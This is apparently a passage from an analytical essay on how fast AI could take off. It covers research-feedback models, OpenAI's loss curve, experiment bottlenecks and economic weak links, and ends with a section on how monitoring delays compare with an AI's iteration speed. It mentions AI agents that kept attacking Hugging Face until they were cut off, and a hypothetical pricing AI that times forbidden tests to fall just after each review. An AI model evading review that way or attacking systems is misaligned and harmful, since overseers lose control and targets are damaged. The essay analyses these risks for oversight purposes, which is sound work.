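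Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates two ways AI can speed up research. In his model, *capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and *efficiency* is how much work it gets out of each chip on those tasks. An intelligence explosion requires both to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, progress has to wait for people to do the remaining tasks. Improving capability alone forces the AI to spread a fixed number of chips over more and more tasks.

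On recent trends, each doubling of total research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, which is close to the minimum factor of 2 that the loop needs. Capability appears to be growing much faster than the loop requires. Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from the ranges in published evidence, and 49% of them led to an explosion. He stresses that this is not a probability. None of the combinations with efficiency progress in the slowest fifth of its range led to an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

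Tadepalli's model includes the computing power that runs the AI researchers but not the computing power their experiments need. His results therefore concern whether AI can replace human researchers, and an explosion that looks possible in his model could still stall for lack of experiments. His 49% also can't be compared with Forethought's 10% to 40%, because he counts any lasting acceleration, however long it takes.

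### OpenAI's loss curve

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed that developers use this measure as a basis for shared safety standards.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, for METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of the 13 models. Until February 2026, loss fell by about 0.022 a year, which reduces perplexity by about 2% a year. Since then, it has fallen by 0.156 a year, about seven times faster, which reduces perplexity by 14% a year. At that rate, loss falls more in nine months than it did in the previous four years. Standard scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as training grows, would have suggested a slowdown.

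The ratio of seven depends heavily on the slow period before the break. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The decline averages about 0.06 a year over the two years before the break and the nine months after it, less than three times the earlier rate. Mowshowitz also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but says the sample of code is small, as OpenAI admits.

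Two capability indices did not start rising faster when loss started falling faster. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR note of 5 December about this mismatch. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, by contrast, ability rose a great deal while loss stayed almost flat. A sevenfold change in how fast loss falls therefore does not mean a sevenfold change in how fast AI becomes more useful, including for research.

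A low loss may not be necessary for the feedback loop. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, find it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough that other kinds of further training could turn one into a superhuman AI researcher.

### Did AI cause the acceleration?

Coding agents improved greatly around the time of the break, which fits the idea that AI sped up its own development. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

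But gw offers an explanation that doesn't require AI to have helped. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as the result of two years of research coming together. If gw is right, the break came from ordinary human work that reached the models all at once, followed by larger training runs on chips that had accumulated in the meantime. gw calls this the explanation to beat but doesn't insist that it is true.

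The loss curve doesn't show which of these accounts is right, because loss falls both when a company finds better methods and when it trains a larger model with the old ones. Data on training compute would help separate the two, but little has been public since 2024.

Anthropic's Kaplan writes that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. He also writes that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. This suggests that, at least at Anthropic, recent improvement came mostly from better methods rather than larger final training runs. His point about public compute estimates also weakens studies that rely on them, such as Whitfill and Wu's.

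Yet Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both statements can be true if companies need most of their chips to find better methods and fewer to train the final model, as the 90% estimate for OpenAI suggests. Rapid algorithmic progress at a company with a growing supply of chips doesn't show that progress would continue at the same pace if the supply stopped growing. Kaplan's account also doesn't separate methods AI found from methods people found.

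Similar doubts apply to the broader trend in capabilities. The forum thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, which began in 2024, notes that OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024 and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's acceleration, which coincided with the first *reasoning models*, trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's acceleration could be the same change arriving a year later. Epoch AI also found that the acceleration began at about the time reasoning models appeared. One of its four measures showed no acceleration, possibly because it gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on.

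More direct evidence shows that AI contributes to the research, but doesn't establish how much. Google's AlphaEvolve found improvements that cut a language model's training time by 1%. In a METR survey, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic has reported a roughly fourfold gain among its own staff. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in 2026 as in 2024, and Thomas Kwa of METR infers from this that individual researchers became more than twice as productive. But as the GitHub data showed, the amount of code can grow much faster than the amount of finished work.

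Cunningham and colleagues report that, in tests, recent models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimization problem, but rarely solve complex debugging problems. METR (2026) has developed a measure in which agents work on problems that people have already optimized extensively, and which counts the cost of both labor and experimental compute. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such abilities are becoming harder to measure.

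AI companies could learn much more by experimenting on their own research. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute and comparing their progress. This experiment would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster their teams would work with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If most said extra researchers would barely help without extra compute, that would be evidence for a negative *ρ*, though only for changes as small as a doubling.

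## Does the need for experiments make takeoff slow?

Trading has the shortest tests of the six fields, but a trader may wait longer than a biologist for a reliable answer. The table therefore lists test latency and learning latency separately. The entries are typical values, and individual cases can differ.

| Field | Shortest test | Learning latency | Parallel tests | Reversibility | Feedback quality | Outside visibility |
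|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs and code | Milliseconds | Seconds for a proof, days for a large program | As many as the computers allow | Complete: delete the file | Exact for a proof, partial for a test suite | Almost none |
| Software exploitation | Minutes | Hours on a private copy | Many, because most flaws are unrelated | Complete on a private copy, but nobody can take back stolen data | Clear on a private copy, poorer on a real target | None on a private copy; on a real target, detection takes days or weeks |
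| Online persuasion | Seconds for a click, minutes for an opinion | Hours for clicks, months for lasting opinions, years for votes | Millions of people for clicks, thousands for conversations | Poor: nobody can reset a changed mind | Plentiful for clicks, weak for beliefs and votes | Low, even when the messages are public |
| Trading | Microseconds | Days for the fastest trades, years for most strategies | Many, but the bets are often correlated | Poor: exchanges rarely cancel trades | Exact about profit, poor about its cause | Exchanges record every order, but the public learns little |
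| Laboratory biology | About 3 hours | Days for proteins, years for patients | Hundreds to millions of samples | Good for a plate of chemicals, poor for a patient | Clear for one protein, poor for a whole body | Suppliers and laboratory operators receive the orders |
| AI research | Minutes | Hours or days for small models, months for the largest | As many as the chips allow | Complete, except for the computing power spent | Clear for loss, weaker for ability | Almost none outside the company |

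Because nobody else takes part in them, tests that run entirely inside a computer are fast, and usually also easy to undo and hard for outsiders to notice. A test on voters, patients or a live market has to wait for others to respond, and it changes something the experimenter doesn't own.

In every field except formal proof, the fast tests are mostly proxies. A click stands in for a vote, a plate of chemicals for a patient, a small model for a large one, and a private copy of a program for the real target. An AI can iterate on the proxy at machine speed but may still have to wait to learn whether it has improved the outcome that matters.

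### Who pays when a test can't be undone

Irreversible harm slows an experimenter only if the experimenter bears it. An experimenter who cares only about its own costs will run a test whenever

value of the result > share of the harm it bears × expected harm

Suppose the paint company could skip its tests and sell a new varnish at once. It would learn something worth £20,000, but the expected damage to customers' fences is £100,000. A company that must pay for all the damage will test on panels first. If it expects to pay for only a tenth, its own expected cost is £10,000, so it will experiment on customers' fences instead.

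The earlier cases fit this rule. Traders who lose their own money have to stop when it runs out. By contrast, the agents that broke into Hugging Face kept making new attempts until the company cut them off, while the company had to rebuild the servers and replace the credentials. A criminal who wipes a company's backups doesn't suffer from the loss of the data.

Laws can make companies pay for the harm they cause. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes industries where companies once competed by neglecting safety, among them meatpacking, mining and steamboats. They could do this because the harm fell on workers and customers, and they stopped once regulation made them pay for it. Similarly, the self-driving car company Cruise, which expanded more aggressively than its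 rival Waymo and had a worse safety record, lost its license and fell behind.

So risky experiments are slow partly because institutions slow them down, and institutions can do this only to experimenters they can penalize. An AI system has no license or savings of its own to lose, so any restraint has to come from its training or from an operator who will be held responsible.

### Four premises

The bottleneck argument is persuasive when its steps stay implicit. Written out, it needs four premises:

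1. Progress toward the outcome in question requires experiments.
2. Those experiments have a minimum duration.
3. Thought, simulation and parallel tests cannot replace them.
4. The fields with slow experiments lie on the path to that outcome.

If all four hold, the outcome takes at least the number of serial rounds times the minimum length of a round. A 90-day takeoff has room for 2,160 one-hour rounds, 90 one-day rounds or three one-month rounds, but not for a one-year round.

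Scientific progress nearly always requires experiments, even if they are only computations, but some outcomes don't require scientific progress. For example, an attacker with a working exploit can use it on thousands of unpatched machines without discovering anything. The need for experiments therefore constrains the search for a cure for Alzheimer's disease much more than it constrains some kinds of harm.

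### How short could the slow experiments become?

Biology gives the best evidence that some experiments have a minimum duration, because researchers can't make cells and animals grow faster at will. But published timetables are much longer than that minimum. The GPT-5 and Ginkgo project took six months to complete six rounds, which would have taken a little over five days if only the reactions and the model's thinking had taken time.

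Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), tried to estimate how much of the rest AI could remove. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic and a former biologist. He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. Five things would still limit it:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells, hardware and people take time to respond, and many experiments have to follow one another.
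- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead, however clever they are.
- **Constraints from humans.** Laws, habits and the duty not to hurt people rule out some shortcuts.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light.

Amodei expects these limits, except for physical laws, to slow AI a lot at first and less over time. For instance, an AI might develop a test on cells that replaces a much slower one on animals. He says an aligned AI wouldn't want to break laws or harm people, which means the human constraints would slow a misaligned AI less than an aligned one.

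He forecasts that AI could achieve the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. That is roughly a tenfold speedup, so by Amdahl's law it requires eliminating about 90% of the time research now takes. Thinking took up far less than 90% of the time in the laboratory projects described earlier, so the forecast can come true only if AI also reduces the number of rounds of experiments, pursues many discoveries at once and removes organizational delays.

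Amodei thinks greater intelligence can speed up biology despite the need for experiments. He estimates that the field makes about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or method, and that these discoveries drive more than half of its progress. Some came much later than they could have. Biologists had known since the 1980s of the bacterial immune mechanism behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit any gene. A shortage of insight explains that delay better than a shortage of laboratory time. But the example was chosen in hindsight, and there is no record of the neglected observations that would have led nowhere.

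He is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very skeptical of 100 years of progress in one. Independent discoveries can be made in parallel, but one year is only long enough for a few animal experiments in sequence, so nearly everything would have to work the first time.

One commenter in the forum discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* considers this too cautious and asks how anyone could be confident that there is no way to speed up or avoid most of these bottlenecks. Nobody can be confident of that, but the commenter doesn't identify a faster method. The objection is a reason to treat a wider range of speeds as plausible, but it doesn't show that the fastest ones are likely.

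Clinical trials are the hardest part of the forecast to defend. Amodei blames much of their length on drugs that barely work, which need huge trials to show any benefit. By Lehr's rule, a drug that helps 45% of patients when a placebo helps 35% needs 384 patients per group, but one that helps 80% needs only about 20. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough.

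A drug's effectiveness doesn't make its safety easier to measure. A trial needs about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000. If the side effect takes five years to appear, adding more patients won't reveal it sooner. Amodei acknowledges a similar problem with drugs against aging, whose benefits would take decades to confirm. He hopes for a biological marker that shows quickly whether a drug is working. That marker would be another proxy test, and researchers would first have to establish that it predicts longer lives.

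### Can better reasoning replace experiments?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue on the companion site to If Anyone Builds It that a good enough reasoner would need far fewer experiments than people do. They accept that even very fast thinkers must sometimes wait for results, but they argue that people who have to wait look for ways to shorten the wait, and that an AI would do this better.

The number of tests a project runs depends partly on how hard each one is to run. Programmers can test a change in seconds, so they try things constantly and fix whatever breaks. Engineers who build a space probe get one launch, so they plan for years and equip it with general-purpose instruments that they can later use for experiments nobody had thought of before the launch. An AI for which an hour's wait felt like a month would presumably plan its tests as carefully as the probe's engineers do.

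This works for probes partly because physicists can calculate an orbit very accurately. Biologists have no equations that accurate for a liver. Simulated voters and tests on old share prices were unreliable too. Prediction has replaced slow experiments only where scientists already had a lot of accurate data, as they did for protein shapes.

The second example is the Human Genome Project, which its planners expected to take 15 years and cost $3 billion. It took 13 years and came in $300 million under budget. Researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years with improved methods, which shows how much a better method can speed up one step. But someone had to develop those methods first, so the whole project went only about 15% faster than planned.

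Yudkowsky and Soares's most ambitious example is Albert Einstein. His general theory of relativity predicts that the Sun's gravity bends starlight by a particular amount, and astronomers confirmed this during an eclipse in 1919. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the test came eight years after the theory but delayed no real scientific progress, because careful thinkers could already tell that Einstein was right. His theory explained a small, long-known irregularity in Mercury's orbit that Isaac Newton's theory could not. Scientists gave this less credit because the observations were older than the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the rule of discounting older observations a crutch for people prone to bias and cheating. They also say that a civilization with satellites could have tested the theory with clocks in less than a day.

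Einstein predicted the bending of starlight in 1911, eight years before the eclipse, but his figure was half the correct one. He reached the right figure only in November 1915, as he was completing the theory. A good measurement between those dates would have contradicted him. One of the best reasoners in history therefore had the wrong answer for half of the period in which the test was supposedly unnecessary.

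Einstein's reasoning also depended on slow observation, as Mercury shows. The irregularity in its orbit is 43 arcseconds a century, about the width of a small coin seen from 100 meters, and astronomers could detect it only because earlier astronomers had recorded the planet's position for generations. Einstein used those records instead of running an experiment of his own. Similarly, the one day given for the satellite clock test excludes the decades it took to develop satellites.

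In 1846, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier deduced from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus that an unknown planet must be pulling on it, and observers found Neptune almost exactly where he said. After identifying the irregularity in Mercury's orbit in 1859, he applied the same reasoning and proposed a planet called Vulcan. Astronomers looked for it for decades, but it does not exist. Both deductions were intelligent and fitted the data, and only new observations showed which was right.

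None of this refutes the general point. Einstein's theory gave the 43 arcseconds with no adjustable numbers, so the old data were strong evidence for it. If a trading AI tries a thousand rules on the same prices, some rule will fit by luck, so the fit is weak evidence. Reasoning can replace more new experiments when the existing data are precise and there are few possible explanations. Fundamental physics is unusually favorable in both respects, while medicine and politics are among the least favorable fields.

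Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI could also save time by building something that works whichever theory is true. They say the designers of the GPS satellites did this by including one clock that used Einstein's theory and one that did not. Covering two theories takes one extra clock, but ten uncertain yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible combinations of answers, and a drug can't be designed to suit all of them.

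### Slow growth of the economy

Whether takeoff requires progress in slow fields depends on which outcome "takeoff" refers to. People often treat slow economic growth, slow growth in AI capability and slow arrival of serious harm as one conclusion, but each depends on different fields.

An economy needs nearly all its parts to work together. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, model production as a set of essential tasks, so the scarcest tasks, the *weak links*, limit total output. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) traces the idea to the Challenger disaster, in which a faulty rubber seal destroyed the space shuttle although its other parts worked.

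Suppose that AI makes some tasks infinitely productive and leaves the others as they were. If those tasks account for a share *s* of gross domestic product (GDP), then

GDP afterwards / GDP before = (1 / (1 − *s*))^(*σ* / (1 − *σ*))

*σ* measures how easily more of one thing makes up for a shortage of another, as in the formula for AI research. The table shows GDP as a multiple of its original level.

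| Tasks with infinite productivity | *σ* = 0.3 | *σ* = 0.5 | *σ* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Half of all labor (a third of GDP) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 95% of the economy | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti set *σ* to 0.3. At that value, infinitely productive software would raise GDP by less than 1%. If a third of the economy, the share they use to represent all cognitive work, became infinitely productive, GDP would rise by 19%. In the last row, the same degree of automation multiplies GDP by either 3.6 or 8,000, depending on *σ*.

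In simulations of future economic growth, the rate rises from about 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075 if machines keep improving relative to workers as they have across American business since 1950. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and simulated income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

These numbers depend heavily on how many tasks firms automated in each period, which Jones and Tonetti estimated by asking ChatGPT's research tool, a step they call heroic. If the true rate was half of what ChatGPT reported, their minimum estimate of the machines' annual advantage over workers falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement about growth to how seriously each side takes weak links. Bayesian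 Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because it expects automation to come sooner than Jones and Tonetti allow.

This work has little bearing on whether experiments slow takeoff, though people sometimes cite it in support of the bottleneck argument. In the model, new ideas come from spending part of GDP on research, and no experiment has a minimum duration. The weak links are tasks that machines can't yet do well. The length of clinical trials therefore has no effect on whether growth in the model is slow or explosive.

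Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends more directly on trial and error. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because new AI methods have to be turned into useful products and then spread through organizations that must change how they work. Each stage involves its own experiments. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved by repeatedly driving and collecting data, but they took more than two decades because safety limited how much each round of driving could expand on the last.

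Another of their examples is a tool that the software company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, and its poor performance was discovered only when hospitals used it and it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made.

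Organizations also learn slowly from each other, because much of what their staff know isn't written down and privacy rules restrict data sharing. Factory owners took nearly 40 years to get large gains from electricity, because they first had to work out new building layouts and new ways of organizing the work. AI might design a better layout in an afternoon, but people would still have to rebuild the factory and learn to work in it.

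Growth in the economy as a whole clearly depends on progress in slow fields. Gradual growth is therefore the more likely outcome for the next several years, though the case for it weakens as AI and robots take over more of the remaining tasks. Slow GDP growth also doesn't mean slow progress in everything people value. Conversable Economist points out that AI research might add decades of healthy life, which could matter more than its effect on output.

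### Slow growth of AI capability

AI can become more capable without clinical trials or factory visits, because its progress depends on code, experiments with models and the supply of chips. Of the six fields, only the two that run on computers are directly involved in that progress.

AI has improved quickly without a matching rise in US economic growth. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its capability index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in 2024 AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time on a benchmark that asks them to reproduce research results, and that they had saturated it fifteen months later. In May 2026 the US economy was still growing at about its average rate. Economic statistics therefore gave no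 indication of how fast AI was improving, though the period is short and any effects on growth may come later.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept this separation. In a guide to their essay in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they say they expect slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly, so neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their thesis. But they doubt that AI could reach superintelligence by improving itself, because they think the main obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie outside its technical design. That claim needs separate evidence, since delays in hospitals don't stop an AI company from training its next model.

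Experiments slow AI research, but by less than they slow medicine. The forum post *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI makes engineers at AI companies about 1.6 times as fast but makes overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, partly because experiments also need computing power. If Amdahl's law applies here, engineering accounts for roughly 35% to 45% of the time. Even instant engineering would then make progress only about 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast, unless AI also improved other parts of the work, such as the choice of experiments or the use of chips.

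The longest single test is a full training run, which takes three or four months, so only three or four can run in sequence in a year. A takeoff within weeks would be impossible if every large gain required a full run, but some gains don't. Reinforcement learning on an existing model has produced large improvements, and better tools can make a finished model more useful within days. The minimum time that experiments take is therefore a stronger argument against a takeoff in minutes or days than against one over several months. The likelihood of a takeoff over months depends mostly on how well small experiments can replace large ones, which is still disputed.

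A takeoff may also be uneven. An AI could become far better than people at software and mathematics, where it can practice at machine speed, while remaining mediocre at predicting the long-term effects of a drug. Whether the takeoff counted as fast or slow would then depend on which abilities one measured.

### Slow arrival of serious harm

A project that needs several fields has to wait for the slowest, while harm can come from whichever is fastest. If *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on are the times AI needs to become highly effective in each field, then roughly

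time until the whole project succeeds = the largest of *t*₁, *t*₂, …

time until the first serious harm = the smallest *t* among the fields where serious harm is possible

Suppose AI takes one year to become extremely good at breaking into computers, five years to run factories and fifteen to transform medicine. An economic boom that needed all three would be fifteen years away, but a wave of computer break-ins could come after one year. Slowing medical research further would delay the boom but not the break-ins.

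In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) expects slow growth because weak links delay the benefits of AI. He argues that weak links may also bring its risks forward, because breaking one link can disable the whole chain. His example is an AI with superhuman programming skills that helps someone hack the financial system. The attacker only needs to stop one part of the banking system from working, not make the system better.

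Narayanan and Kapoor, who are among the best-known proponents of the view that AI's economic impact will be slow, agree that this slowness doesn't protect against attackers. In *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they note that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process by which organizations adopt new technology. They are relatively optimistic for a different reason, which is that defenders can use AI too. For years, automated tools have found software flaws far faster than people can, and although anyone could download these tools, they have mainly helped defenders.

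Finding a software flaw doesn't protect an organization until it installs a patch, which often takes weeks. A hospital may rightly spend years checking an AI tool for diagnosing sepsis, but that caution doesn't protect its network. Its booking system may stay open to attack the whole time, because an attacker can test attacks on a private copy in minutes.

Besides the Hugging Face intrusion, LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* lists two more incidents that came to light later: one in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software to programmers, and a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. These incidents show that AI can do damage on live networks well before it transforms the economy, but not that catastrophic damage is close. As described earlier, the number of newly published flaws that attackers quickly exploited barely changed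 in early 2026.

AI would probably cause harm more slowly through persuasion than through software, at least if the harm required changing many votes, because elections give an AI few chances to learn. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests. AI has since beaten expert debaters at changing opinions and professional canvassers at raising donations. But the donors gave up at most £1, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected that people often willingly give a small bonus to charity. Their prediction therefore remains largely untested.

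Slow laboratory work does delay harms that depend on it. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a biological attack would also require materials, specialized equipment and practical skill, and that governments can strengthen controls on these steps now. That protection covers only harms that require physical work. It also depends on laboratories securing their records, orders and equipment, which increasingly run on the kinds of networks that AI can already attack.

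## What monitoring would catch rapid iteration

Suppose a hotel chain lets an AI set its room prices, and a manager reviews the bookings every Monday. If the AI starts testing forbidden prices just after a review and changes a price every hour, it can finish 168 rounds before the next one. If it tested new room layouts instead, and builders needed a month for each, the first test would be less than a quarter done by the next review.

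rounds completed before anyone responds = detection delay / round time

| Detection delay | One-minute rounds | One-hour rounds | One-day rounds | 30-day rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 5 | 0.08 | Almost none | Almost none |
| 2 days | 2,880 | 48 | 2 | 0.07 |
| 7 days | 10,080 | 168 | 7 | 0.23 |
| 14 days | 20,160 | 336 | 14 | 0.47 |
| 122 days | 175,680 | 2,928 | 122 | 4.1 |

The two-day figure is about how long Hugging Face took to notice its intruders in July 2026. The last two rows are Mandiant's medians for all intrusions and for espionage.

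By the same formula, monitoring can stop a project in time only if the monitoring delay is shorter than the number of rounds the project needs times the length of a round. The GPT-5 and Ginkgo project took six rounds of a month each, so an observer had half a year to notice it. The Wisconsin enzyme search needed 20 rounds, which take 7.5 days on the team's own robots, so a weekly review could come as late as the 19th round. Automating a laboratory therefore removes some of the protection that slow experiments used to give.

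Parallel tests don't change the count. A thousand copies of the hotel AI would still complete only 168 rounds in the week.

The formula treats the delay as fixed, but with some monitors each round brings a new chance of an alarm. If that chance is 5%, the alarm comes after 20 rounds on average, which is 20 hours for hourly rounds and 20 months for monthly ones. If somebody then takes two days to respond, that allows another 48 hourly rounds but hardly any monthly ones. With hourly rounds, doubling the chance of an alarm to 10% prevents ten rounds on average, while responding in one day instead of two prevents 24.

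Responses can take longer than that. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company had shut down the workloads of the research models involved by 23 July, four days after its own alert.

### Four places to watch from

The model provider, the computing or laboratory service, the target, or a regulator can notice an AI's experiments.

| Observer | What it can see | What it usually can't see | How it can intervene |
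|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Requests, replies and how fast they come | What happens outside its service, and any use of other companies' models | Close the account |
| Computing or laboratory service | Who pays, how much they use and when; a laboratory also sees each experiment | What the customer wants the results for | Refuse the order or cut off the customer |
| Target | Traces on its own systems | Rehearsals on private copies | Block access and replace passwords |
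| Regulator | Reports from many companies | Whatever nobody reports | Demand information, order changes or impose fines |

A model provider can notice an attack early because it can see rehearsals as well as the final attack. But it has to guess the purpose of what it sees, since a request to look for flaws in a booking program reads much the same whether the program's owner or a thief sends it. The target sees less, but it knows whom it has authorized to use its systems. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists signs that a target can look for, such as many actions running in parallel, needless repetition and routes through a network that a person wouldn't take. It also warns that traditional security monitoring struggles with attacks by AI agents.

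An experiment on people's opinions may leave no trace. The Reddit users in the Zurich team's experiment never raised the alarm in the five months before the moderators told them about it.

In AI research, one company often provides the model, controls the computers and runs the experiments, and nobody outside the company is a target. Unless a regulator is monitoring the company, outsiders have to wait for it to publish something. The losses that OpenAI released in November 2026 had been falling faster since about February, so the public learned of the acceleration about nine months after it began.

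### A campaign that a provider detected

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the company, as the model's provider, detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude against about 30 organizations in mid-September 2025. At the peak, the group made thousands of requests, at a sustained rate of several per second. Over the next ten days Anthropic investigated, closed accounts as it identified them, and notified affected organizations and the authorities.

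Three requests a second would be 10,800 an hour, far more than people could type. But a high rate shows only that a program is sending the requests. The 64 copies of Claude that rewrote Bun were also very active while doing what their owner wanted.

Anthropic says that the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection. It doesn't say when the group started, so outsiders can't work out how long detection took. An account that stayed open for the full ten days after the first detection would have had time for 240 hourly rounds, although many accounts may have closed much sooner.

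The company's other figures have a similar gap. Anthropic analyzed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, a subset of all the accounts it banned in that period. It found them through automated safeguards and human investigation. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* adds that the company also follows up public information and tips from partners. This is good evidence that a provider can catch misuse, but we can't tell what share it catches without knowing how many accounts it missed. A provider could estimate that share by having its own staff run harmless imitations of an attack and counting how many the monitors flag.

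### Trading: automatic brakes

Markets have the most automatic monitoring of the six fields. Losses there can grow within seconds, and every exchange already has a computer that receives each order.

The Flash Crash, which eased after a five-second pause, led US exchanges to introduce pauses for individual shares. Each share may trade only within a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. If the price reaches the edge of the band and stays there for 15 seconds, trading stops for at least five minutes. Other rules halt the whole stock market for 15 minutes after a fall of 7% or 13%, and for the rest of the day after a fall of 20%. The 7% rule halted trading four times in March 2020.

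These pauses do stop trading, but it is harder to show whether they calm a market, because nobody can rerun the day without them. On 24 August 2015, trading paused 1,278 times across 471 shares and funds. Critics argued that the pauses added to the confusion, because traders couldn't value a fund while some of the shares it held weren't trading.

A *pre-trade limit* acts sooner still, by blocking an order before it reaches the market. US brokers have been required to have such limits since 2011, but the limits can't stop any orders until a firm builds them into its software. Knight Capital lost its $460 million in 2012, and the SEC fined it $12 million for inadequate controls.

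Audit trails let investigators reconstruct what a program did, but only after the fact. US brokers send their order records to a shared database by the next morning, which is too late to interrupt a program that trades in microseconds. Regulators set up the database after the Flash Crash, which had taken them almost five months to report on.

None of these controls is designed to detect learning. Trading firms experiment lawfully every day, and the rules only limit the damage a failed experiment can do.

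### Advertising: public archives that somebody has to read

In the European Union, the largest online platforms must keep a public archive of the advertisements they show. Each entry must include who paid for the advertisement, when it ran and how many people it reached, and must stay available for a year after the advertisement last appeared. If the library campaigners ran forty versions of one message, anyone could find them and guess that a test was under way. But the archive doesn't show how many clicks each version drew, and it doesn't alert anyone, so how soon the test is noticed depends on when somebody looks.

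The archives have also been incomplete. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million, partly for shortcomings in its archive and for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

Since October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator have also been able to request unpublished data from these platforms. The data could reveal much more about how an experiment worked, but only afterwards. If approval, delivery and analysis took three months, an experiment on clicks could complete 2,160 hourly rounds in that time.

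Companies also publish reports on the misuse they have stopped. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes an Anthropic report, released on 10 September 2026, that covers influence campaigns and other misuse. Anthropic disrupted the activity between December 2025 and August 2026, so the public may have learned of a campaign up to nine months after the company ended it. Like the count of banned accounts, such a report includes only the cases somebody caught.

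None of these archives covers private conversations with a chatbot, where the provider is usually the only observer. In the experiments described earlier, such conversations changed opinions more than short messages did.

### Laboratories: checks before the first round

A cloud laboratory or a DNA supplier can check a customer before it starts work. If the check catches a problem, the detection delay is zero and the experimenter completes no rounds. Many DNA suppliers belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members agree to check both the customer and the DNA sequence. Software can compare a sequence with a list of dangerous ones, but a person usually has to decide what to do about a doubtful order.

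The published evidence on whether this works is not reassuring. In 2023, with the FBI's approval, researchers placed test orders that screening should have stopped, and 36 of 38 suppliers filled them. Some suppliers may have improved their screening since then. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of cloud laboratories.

Slow rounds give these companies time to catch an order they missed. For example, a supplier that reviews its records every week can still interrupt a project with monthly rounds during the first round.

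### What AI companies have to report

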